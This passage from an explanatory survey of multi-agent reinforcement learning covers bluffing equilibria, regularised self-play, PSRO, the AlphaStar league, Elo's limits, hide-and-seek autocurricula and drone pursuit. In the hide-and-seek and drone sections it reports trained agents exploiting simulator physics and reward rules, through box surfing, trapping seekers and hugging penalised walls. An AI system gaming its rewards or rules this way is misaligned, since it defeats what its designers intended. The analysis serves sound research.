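If player 1 always bluffs with low cards or never does, player 2 can hold player 1's average winnings to 0. Betting a third of the low cards guarantees player 1 an average of 1/3, because one bet in four is then a bluff and player 2 loses 1 on average whether it calls or folds. Player 2's equilibrium policy is to call two bets in three. Against that policy, a bluff loses 1 on average, the same as folding the low card. Player 1 profits through its high cards, which earn 5/3 on average instead of the 1 they would earn if player 2 folded to every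 bet.

Bluffing in this sense means playing a weak hidden position like a strong one, at a rate that opponents cannot exploit. It depends on player 2 not seeing the card. If the card were visible, player 2 would call every bet on a low card and the bluffs would stop. Bluffing does not require an intention to deceive, and nothing in the calculation represents what player 2 believes. Guinness's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* reports similar caution among the researchers behind DeepNash, an agent that DeepMind built for the board game Stratego in 2022. They thought that words like "bluff" might well refer to mental states that DeepNash cannot have.

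### How regularisation stops the cycling

Such frequencies are hard for standard algorithms to learn. A value-based agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot mix actions. A policy-gradient agent can mix them, but in plain self-play its probabilities tend to cycle. If it plays rock slightly too often, the next updates favour paper, then scissors, then rock again.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a method that damps this motion, called magnetic mirror descent. Each update picks the policy π that maximises

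(average value of the actions under π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty is the regularisation, with strength α, and pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" ρ, usually the policy that chooses all actions equally often. The second penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ, and a larger η permits larger updates.

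In rock-paper-scissors, when a policy plays each move about a third of the time, an update with step size η and magnet strength α multiplies its distance from equilibrium by about √(1 + η²/3) / (1 + αη). With η = 0.3 and no magnet, the factor is 1.015 and the policy spirals outwards. With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.985 and the policy spirals in towards equilibrium, so there is no need to store and average old versions.

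In this game, the magnet and the equilibrium happen to be the same, with a probability of one third for each action. But in the card game, the pull towards equal probabilities would raise the bluffing rate above one third. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that a fixed magnet with a constant α leads to a "quantal response equilibrium", in which players favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and exploitability stays above zero. One remedy is to weaken the pull as training proceeds.

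Ordinary policy-gradient methods have similar features. The most widely used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update and often includes an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. Rudolph and colleagues therefore expected such methods to match specialised algorithms based on fictitious play and other game-theoretic procedures. They tested seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe variants with concealed moves, and computed exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms did not outperform the generic policy-gradient methods. The comparison covers one version of each specialised approach, four of the five games resemble one another, and all runs stopped at 10 million steps.

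In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Fan and Farina identified a weakness in how PPO usually evaluates actions. PPO relies on an estimate of each action's advantage, the amount by which the action beats the policy's average in the same situation. The standard estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), also adds up prediction errors from later steps in the game. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies picks heads, and player 2, who cannot see the choice, picks either side with equal probability. The true advantage of heads is 0, but the estimate in any one game can be 1 or −1, depending on player 2's pick. Such noise fades in single-agent tasks as the policy settles on its best actions, but it persists in hidden-information games because equilibrium play remains random.

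Fan and Farina's alternative estimates a value for every available action and averages these values using the policy's probabilities, so the result does not depend on which action was drawn. In mid-sized games, it lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned standard methods. Their agent also beat the previous best program at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

### Stratego and Generals.io

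In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presented Ataraxos, the first agent to outplay the best humans at Stratego.

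Ataraxos learned by playing against its current or very recent versions. One network chose the starting arrangement and another chose the moves. The researchers used strong regularisation and large updates early in training, then reduced both. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play lost its randomness. The agent stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

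Before each move in a match, Ataraxos also searches ahead. A separate network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The agent then plays out candidate moves against many such predictions and adjusts its move probabilities based on the results.

| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
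| Games at a Stratego World Championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The series was a harder test than a single match, but it does not measure exploitability, which cannot be computed exactly because Stratego is far too large. Strong Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically to exploit them.

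The agent randomises its play, as hidden information requires. It draws a new arrangement of pieces for every game, and surrounds its flag with bombs, the usual protection, only about two-thirds of the time. Players observed that it used some bluffs less often than humans do, and used others that humans consider too risky. The bluffing cannot have come from the network that guesses hidden pieces, because the researchers trained that network on games played by the finished policy.

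Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the cells next to their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for the game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent learned without human demonstrations and played only against its current version, rather than a population of different opponents like the leagues used for StarCraft II. Its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To make early wins possible, the researchers first placed the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart, then gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28 cells.

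In a two-month trial on the public one-against-one ladder, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans were 189–67 and 32–18. In a separate comparison, intermediate rewards sped up early training, but their benefit shrank from 150 Elo points at 24 hours to 90 at 48 hours. Straka and colleagues used the standard GAE estimator, so the noise that Fan and Farina identified did not prevent superhuman play.

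The researchers played matches with a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update onwards, the averaged network led the latest one by an average of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the agent no longer meets in training. Fictitious play has a similar benefit, although it averages policies rather than parameters.

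Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both succeeded with training against the latest version of themselves, the method that did worst in the sumo experiments. Regularisation may explain part of the difference, since both agents had a term that kept their play random, while Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus. The games and the scale of training also differed, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

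## Training with a population of different agents

In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier versions of itself, which may share its weaknesses. Population training uses several distinct agents, so each one faces more varied opponents. The population also preserves old strategies as opponents after the newest agent has stopped using them. Some populations include exploiters, which train only to find weaknesses in the other agents.

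### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, usually an approximate one found by reinforcement learning. The method has five steps:

1. Start with a small pool of policies for each player, such as one policy that acts at random.
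2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a one-move game in which each player picks a policy from the pool, and solve it for the probabilities of picking each one.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The opponents do not learn during this step, so the new policy faces a stable environment.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, fill in the missing table entries and return to step 3.

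In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a pool that contains only rock, the method finishes in three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response | Average payoff of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

At first, the choices follow the endless cycle of best responses described earlier. But rock is still in the pool when scissors is added, so the solver can mix all three strategies, and no new strategy gains anything against the mixture. Exploitability stays at 1 until the pool contains all three.

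Step 3 can use different rules. Putting all the weight on the newest policy produces the endless cycle, weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights in a two-player game gives an older algorithm called double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every policy at least a small probability, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents is not trained on situations that those opponents never reach.

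The method takes a lot of computation because every new policy requires its own reinforcement learning run. The table also grows quickly with the number of players. With 10 policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. In the worst case, the pool must include every strategy in the game, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once and does not store the table.

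In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO performed poorly in three of the five games. In a fourth, a small board game with hidden moves, it reached an exact equilibrium in some runs but not others. The limit of 10 million steps may have hurt its performance, since PSRO has to divide its steps among many policies. Newer variants try to make PSRO more efficient, including *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026). *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can interpret.

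### The AlphaStar league

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three "races" with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, which trained in a league of twelve learning agents and their saved copies. All twelve started from networks trained to imitate the human players in 971,000 recorded games.

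| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% past players from the whole league, 15% past players that cause particular trouble | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if the exploiter wins too rarely | After every saved copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players from the whole league | After a saved copy, with 25% probability |

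A main exploiter saves a copy once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when a time limit expires. It then starts again and may find a different weakness. An exploiter's strategy can be easy to beat, because its purpose is to give the main agents something to defend against.

The league chooses past opponents by the prioritised rule from the previous section, with weights of (1 − x)^p for a win rate of x. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing by their sum, 0.90, gives the shares in the second row:

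| Rule | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the third rule, which favours opponents near their own level.

Prioritising opponents matters most when a dangerous one is rare. Suppose an agent beats 899 past players 95% of the time and one exploiter only 20% of the time. The agent would play about 0.1% of its games against the exploiter if opponents were chosen uniformly, but 22% under the rule with p = 2.

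After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players. In anonymous online games, the final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the imitation networks placed above 84%. Because opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, these games did not test whether people could learn to exploit it.

Vinyals and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one component to see what changes, on one map with one race. They measured strength by Elo, a rating computed from match results. For whole leagues, they used relative population performance, the expected result when agents from two populations play each other and the agents are chosen with equilibrium probabilities.

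| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters helped on both measures. However, the test opponents for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters. Only the largest league had trained against this type of agent, so familiarity may explain part of its lead.

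A second comparison used main agents alone and varied the choice of opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1540 | 71% |
| Current only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised past only | 1273 | 70% |
| Uniform past only | 1143 | 69% |

Agents that trained only against current opponents had almost the highest Elo but had usually forgotten how to beat at least one earlier version. Agents that trained only against past versions remembered more but improved more slowly.

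Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters. Without it, the rating fell from 1540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in bot. Main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for following the order of construction from a human game, and all agents were penalized for departing from the imitation network's choices. AlphaStar's openings are therefore not necessarily emergent.

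During training, the network that estimated future reward also received the opponent's observations, as a centralised critic does. In another ablation, removing this information reduced the agents' win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 82% to 22%.

### Population-based training

Population-based training uses a population to tune the learning process itself. Every learning algorithm has settings, such as the size of each update, and poor settings can ruin a run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained many networks in parallel, each with its own settings. In one version of the method, each member repeats four steps:

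1. Train for several million steps with the current settings.
2. Measure recent performance, for example the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If the member ranks in the bottom 20%, replace its network and settings with those of a random member of the top 20%.
4. After such a replacement, multiply each setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.

Copying lets one member build on another's progress. In a toy problem, two workers tried to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9. One could reduce only a and the other only b, so each got stuck at about 0.4 when working alone. When the weaker worker copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly changed its direction, they reached the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

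On a set of 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, the best agent from a population of 40 averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 networks with random, fixed settings. Populations of 10 or fewer gave unreliable results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. Training with the final settings from the start worked less well, so changing the settings during training mattered too.

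These tasks were single-player, but in a multi-agent game the members can also play against one another. However, copying makes the members more alike, whereas a league is designed to keep their strategies different.

The settings can also include internal rewards, the values that an agent assigns to events other than winning. Jaderberg and colleagues tuned the weight of one such reward on Atari games, and later agents for the team game Capture the Flag evolved their own internal rewards. This complicates the definition of an emergent strategy, because even if the designers reward only winning, selection can produce an internal reward for a particular event, which trains the agent to seek that event. Anyone judging whether the behaviour is emergent needs to know the evolved rewards as well as the original one.

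### Why one rating cannot represent a cycle

Elo assigns each agent a single number R and predicts that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games, no set of ratings can predict all three results, because A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. If all pairs play equally often, the three agents get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% win rate in every match.

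Adding a copy of B makes the prediction worse. A now has two opponents that it usually beats, and C has two that it usually loses to. If each pair again plays the same number of games, the best-fitting ratings put A about 72 points above B and 144 above C. Elo then predicts that A beats C in 70% of games, although A loses 90% of them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this sensitivity to near-copies. A league produces near-copies whenever it saves an agent that has changed little. The paper also cites evidence of cycles among Go programs and in human chess.

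Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can fail even without cycles, because it assumes that differences in strength add up. If A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 60%, Elo implies that A beats C in about 69%, but in a real game the figure could be 61% or 99%. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because randomised play can narrow the margins between players of different skill.

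The full table of results shows any cycles among the agents. The lowest win rate reveals a weakness that an average hides, as it did in AlphaStar's second ablation.

### The spinning-top account of games

How much cycles matter depends on how strong the strategies are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the variety of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies beat nearly everything and few lose to nearly everything. In the middle, many strategies each beat some others and lose to others.

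"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proved that many games contain very long cycles of strategies. If each player can send n bits through its moves while either player can still win, then any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies is possible. The strategies first identify themselves through their moves, then play to produce the result assigned to that pairing. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000, enough for a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies lose on purpose to certain opponents, so the proof does not show that agents trained to win will encounter such cycles.

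To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs for each of several small board games. They computed an equilibrium, put every program it included into the first group, then removed that group and repeated the process. The size of each group gives the width at that level, and the groups were largest at middling strength. The way the programs were collected may have contributed to this result. Most were search programs that moved at random when their search did not reach the end of the game, so weaker searchers differed from one another, while those whose search reached the end played alike. The StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's own league, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape of this data may reflect the training method more than the game.

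The account predicts that a population is necessary when a learner would otherwise cycle among strategies of the same level. An example is rock, paper, scissors with a fourth strategy that beats the other three, played by a learner that always adopts the weakest strategy that improves its results. If it trains only against its own latest strategy, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it trains against an equal mix of all three, only the fourth strategy improves its results, so it adopts that one. More generally, when a pool covers every style at one level, the next agent can improve only by reaching a higher level.

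In simulations with the collected programs, small pools cycled, while pools above a critical size nearly always led to the strongest strategies. An agent that starts with human data or uses search begins at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover, so it may need only a small pool. The critical size is hard to determine in advance because finding it would require examining the whole game.

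### Strong agents trained without a population

The Stratego program Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent by Straka and colleagues became superhuman without a league. Ataraxos's training method also produced an agent for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with 8 pieces per side. That agent won all four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked human players.

The narrowing of the spinning top at higher skill levels does not easily explain these results. Czarnecki and colleagues found that some games have the opposite shape, with more variety at higher levels. One is Blotto, in which players secretly divide units among several battlefields and must randomise to avoid being predictable. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, appeared similar. Stratego also rewards unpredictability, so strong play probably needs a wide mixture of strategies too.

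A single network can also represent a mixture of strategies. In the earlier card game, one network can mix "always bluff" and "never bluff" in the right proportion by bluffing a third of the time. PSRO builds such mixtures from separate policies, while regularised self-play learns the probabilities within one policy.

AlphaStar's ablations are evidence that exploiters can still help. Its training already encouraged random play and penalised departures from human play, and adding exploiters improved the agents further. The regularisation may have been too weak, since Rudolph and colleagues note that games with hidden information can need more of it than single-agent tasks. StarCraft is also harder to explore, because AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a new strategy may succeed only after thousands of correct choices. A direct test would be to train StarCraft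 agents with strongly regularised self-play and with a league, using the same amount of computing for each, then train new exploiters against both.

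## Hide-and-seek and other arms races of strategy and counter-strategy

When both sides of a contest keep learning, each improvement by one side changes the problem the other has to solve. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learners generate it themselves. They illustrate the idea with a single player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the puzzle into Go, where each player has to adapt as the other improves.

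The best-known demonstration is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI.

### The rules of the game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated 3D arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. After that, every hider receives 1 at each step if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the arena receives −10. Agents receive no explicit reward for using the boxes or ramps.

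An agent can move in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agent sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 range sensors that measure distances in all directions, and a recurrent network for memory.

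One policy network controls every hider and seeker, and each agent's observation includes which team it is on. The researchers trained the network by self-play with PPO and a centralised critic that received the full state. Training a separate network for each agent also produced every phase described below, but took more games.

Building a shelter earns a reward only after the preparation phase, so the discount factor matters. With the γ = 0.998 used here, a reward 96 steps away keeps about 83% of its value, compared with 38% under the γ = 0.99 of the two-item grid game.

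### Six phases

The agents went through as many as six phases. The episode counts are approximate running totals, and the last one comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Phase | New behaviour | Problem it answers | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | Seekers gain by seeing hiders | From the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Seekers have become good at chasing | 25 million |
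| 3. Ramps | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | Locked boxes keep seekers out | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | A ramp gets seekers over the walls of a fort | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | The ramps no longer move | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes as well as the ramps before building | Seekers can ride any loose box | 458 million |

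The hiders keep their earlier strategies as they add new ones. In the sixth phase they still build forts and lock ramps, because a loose ramp would let the seekers return to their third-phase strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who switches to a new choice loses the protection that the previous one offered.

The available actions influenced which counter-strategy the agents found. In a simpler arena with one fixed room and a ramp that no agent could lock, the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes. Hiders also divided the work, often fetching one box each. In the main arena, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

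To identify the phases, Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Reward alone could not identify the phases, because it can stay level both when the teams improve equally and when neither improves. But total movement does not show which way an agent moved a box, and a phase begins when a behaviour appears, even if it does not yet succeed. For example, the hiders' average reward kept falling after surf defence appeared, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

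### Conditions for reaching the later phases

The default training run reached the fourth phase after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, which took 34 hours. Each update used a batch of 64,000 ten-step segments of play. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 did not reach the fourth phase in their allotted training. A run whose critic could see only what the agents saw got only as far as the use of ramps with the same amount of computing.

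The variety of the training worlds also mattered:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the fourth of these worlds, the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps strategies to emerge, but the table supports a narrower claim. As long as there were random walls, fixing the team size and the boxes did not eliminate any phases. Removing the walls makes the worlds less varied, but it also removes hiding places and ready-made sides for a fort, so the experiment does not separate the effects of variety from those of complexity.

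Other groups have reproduced the earlier phases. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for spreading training over thousands of processor cores, reports four phases from a rerun of the environment, ending with ramp locking. Kamal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and used batches of 3,072. These agents learned to chase and to build forts, helped by a training schedule that encouraged basic skills first.

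### Box surfing as invention and exploit

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, so box surfing surprised them. It depends on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so a seeker standing on a box can grab it and push itself along with the box, which a person standing on a crate could not do.

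Surfing is still an invention in the ordinary sense, because the seeker has to fetch a box, line it up with a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step across and steer towards the fort, and none of these steps earns a reward by itself. But the final step requires unrealistic physics, and the sixth phase is only a response to surfing, so two of the six phases depend on one detail of the simulator. Forts, ramp use and ramp locking do not depend on it. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted exploits, together with hiders that left the arena behind a shield of boxes.

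In one variant of the game, the hiders exploited the rules instead of the physics. The seekers gained a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collected, the hiders lost the same amount, and visibility no longer affected the reward. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move on their own but could still be pushed.

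This strategy took about 70 billion steps to appear, in a version that penalised hiders for approaching the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without the penalty it appeared in half the time. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, it took twice as long, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

### Tests of general skill

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything reusable by training their network further on each of five new single-agent tasks. They compared it with an untrained network and with one pretrained to seek out rarely visited states.

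| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploring network |
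| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as the untrained network, but slower learning |

The last result is the most informative because the agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are "entangled", meaning that the network cannot easily separate handling boxes from the situation in which it learned to do so. OpenAI also concluded in its summary of the project that the agent could not use its building skill in other contexts with only a little further training.

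Tests at each phase support this reading. Performance on lock and return rose steadily, and the network from the sixth phase scored 20% higher than the one from the first. But the first-phase network, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later networks on the two construction tasks. It was also the best at object counting, an ability that later training erased. The phases therefore seem to have improved navigation and memory more than any general ability to handle objects. Most of these comparisons rest on three training runs.

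The agents coped better with small changes to the original game. Without further training, they could play with four to six hiders or three or four ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. In the Quanta Magazine article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asks whether such work aims to adapt agents to one niche or to make them able to solve problems in unfamiliar situations, as humans and higher animals do. These results are closer to adaptation to one niche.

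### Why arms races start and stall

Leibo and colleagues call the mechanism "exploration by exploitation". A learner usually has to give up some reward to try something new. In an arms race, the learner may find new behaviour just by pursuing reward, because its old behaviour stops working when the opponent changes.

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested how much tactics depend on an opponent that also learns. Four defenders at one end of a grid tried to survive while an attacker at the other end designed and released hostile units. After 500 episodes in which both sides learned, each of four tactics appeared in 81–98% of games, compared with 9–21% when only one side learned and the other acted at random. In one of these tactics, "flanking", the attacker releases units at both sides of the board almost at once.

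Part of the difference in the attacker's behavior comes from game length, which averaged 83 steps when both sides learned and 14 when the attacker faced random defenders. Per step, the attacker still used its two tactics about four times as often against learning defenders. But random defenders are also incompetent, so the experiment shows that a capable opponent matters, not that the opponent has to be learning at the same time. Comparing training against a fixed, skilled opponent with training against a learning one would show whether simultaneous learning matters. Hill's curve of rising and falling survival times illustrates the idea of an arms race but doesn't plot data from a run, so it adds no evidence that one occurred.

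One way an arms race can stop is by falling into a cycle, like the endless sequence of best responses in rock-paper-scissors. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) gives an example in which two populations, each with two strategies, return to their starting strategies after four switches. The pattern of wins and losses is the same as in Matching Pennies.

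To detect such cycles, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish progress against current, past and all possible opponents. They compared four methods for training simulated predator and prey robots, using random variation and selection instead of reinforcement learning. Three methods drew opponents from archives of earlier robots. The fourth, called Generalist, trained robots against some opponents, tested them against the rest and kept only changes that helped overall. All four made progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved consistently from one stage to the next. In a final tournament scored from 0 to 1, its best predators averaged 0.57, while the other methods' best predators averaged 0.28 to 0.42. However, one prey robot that moved back and forth could make a generally strong Generalist predator spin harmlessly on the spot.

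An arms race also stalls if one side wins outright. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes how a dominant population can become an "unhittable target". The losing side then has nothing to learn from, as in self-play against a far stronger opponent, and the winning side no longer needs to improve. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), this is more likely when the game favours one side. Nolfi and Pagliuca guarded against it by capping the predators' wheel speed at 85% of the prey's. In hide-and-seek, the random worlds may have had a similar effect, since some had too few hiders, or gave them too little time, to close every gap.

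Finally, the environment may be too simple to allow another counter-strategy. Baker and colleagues call their game's strategy space "inherently bounded" and doubt that it contains more than the six phases.

### Drones that catch a drone

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (July 2026) applied an arms race to a practical problem. Three simulated drones carrying nets try to catch a fourth, equally agile drone within 10 seconds. Each agent observes its own motion and the others' relative positions and velocities, and it controls its thrust and rotation directly. The pursuers share one policy network and the evader has its own. Both sides train with centralised critics, as in hide-and-seek.

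The reward specifies more of the behaviour than the hide-and-seek reward does. When the evader is caught, every pursuer gains 10 and the evader loses 10. At each step, the evader gains 0.04 and each pursuer loses 0.04. Agents are also penalised for crashes and collisions, and pursuers receive a small penalty when they are far from the target. Neither side gains anything when the other crashes, since agents might otherwise learn to cause crashes instead of chasing or escaping.

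The two sides took turns to train, each against saved versions of the other. Half the episodes used the latest opponent, and the other half used one chosen by the prioritised rule from AlphaStar's league. The pursuers' version of the rule replaced the win rate with a score that was 0 if the evader escaped, and higher the sooner they caught it. Training took 5 billion steps per side, or about five and a half hours on one graphics card.

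Gavin and Bronz then played 10,000 episodes for each pairing of pursuers and evader. The table gives the share that ended in a catch.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest opponent | Evader trained with prioritised opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written method | 71.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained against a scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
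| Trained with prioritised opponents | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers that had trained against a scripted evader did reasonably well against that evader but almost always failed against the strongest one, usually because they crashed. The pursuers in the last row had trained against earlier versions of the evader in the last column, so the 88.4% partly reflects familiarity. But they also caught 93.3% of the evaders from the separate latest-opponent run, which they had never met. That run's own pursuers caught only 50.9% of these evaders, despite having trained against them.

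Evaders quickly learned to exploit the pursuers' penalty of 30 for leaving the arena. They flew close to the walls, which the pursuers avoided. Gavin and Bronz responded by adding a buffer zone along the walls that only the evader is penalized for entering. The pursuers then learned to exploit the buffer by splitting up, driving the evader towards the edge of its permitted zone and anticipating that it would turn back.

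The pursuers also learned to attack one after another, with one drone rushing in while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second attempt. They seldom encircled the target. Gavin and Bronz suggest either that direct attacks worked against the clumsy evaders of early training and the pursuers were slow to adopt other tactics, or that the small permitted zone, 12 by 12 by 6 metres, made encirclement unnecessary. Training in a larger zone would help distinguish between these explanations. The tactics have been tested only in a simulator with no obstacles, in which every drone knew exactly where the others were.

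## Teamwork that arises from competition between teams

Arms races can also take place between teams. In a zero-sum game between two teams, the members of each team win or lose together, so they have a common interest in beating the other team. Suppose a soccer team earns a reward only for goals. Against weak defenders, a player who dribbles alone scores often and gains little from passing. Once the defenders can stop a lone attacker, passing may lead to more goals. The learning algorithm then reinforces passing, although passing itself earns no reward.

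### Credit assignment
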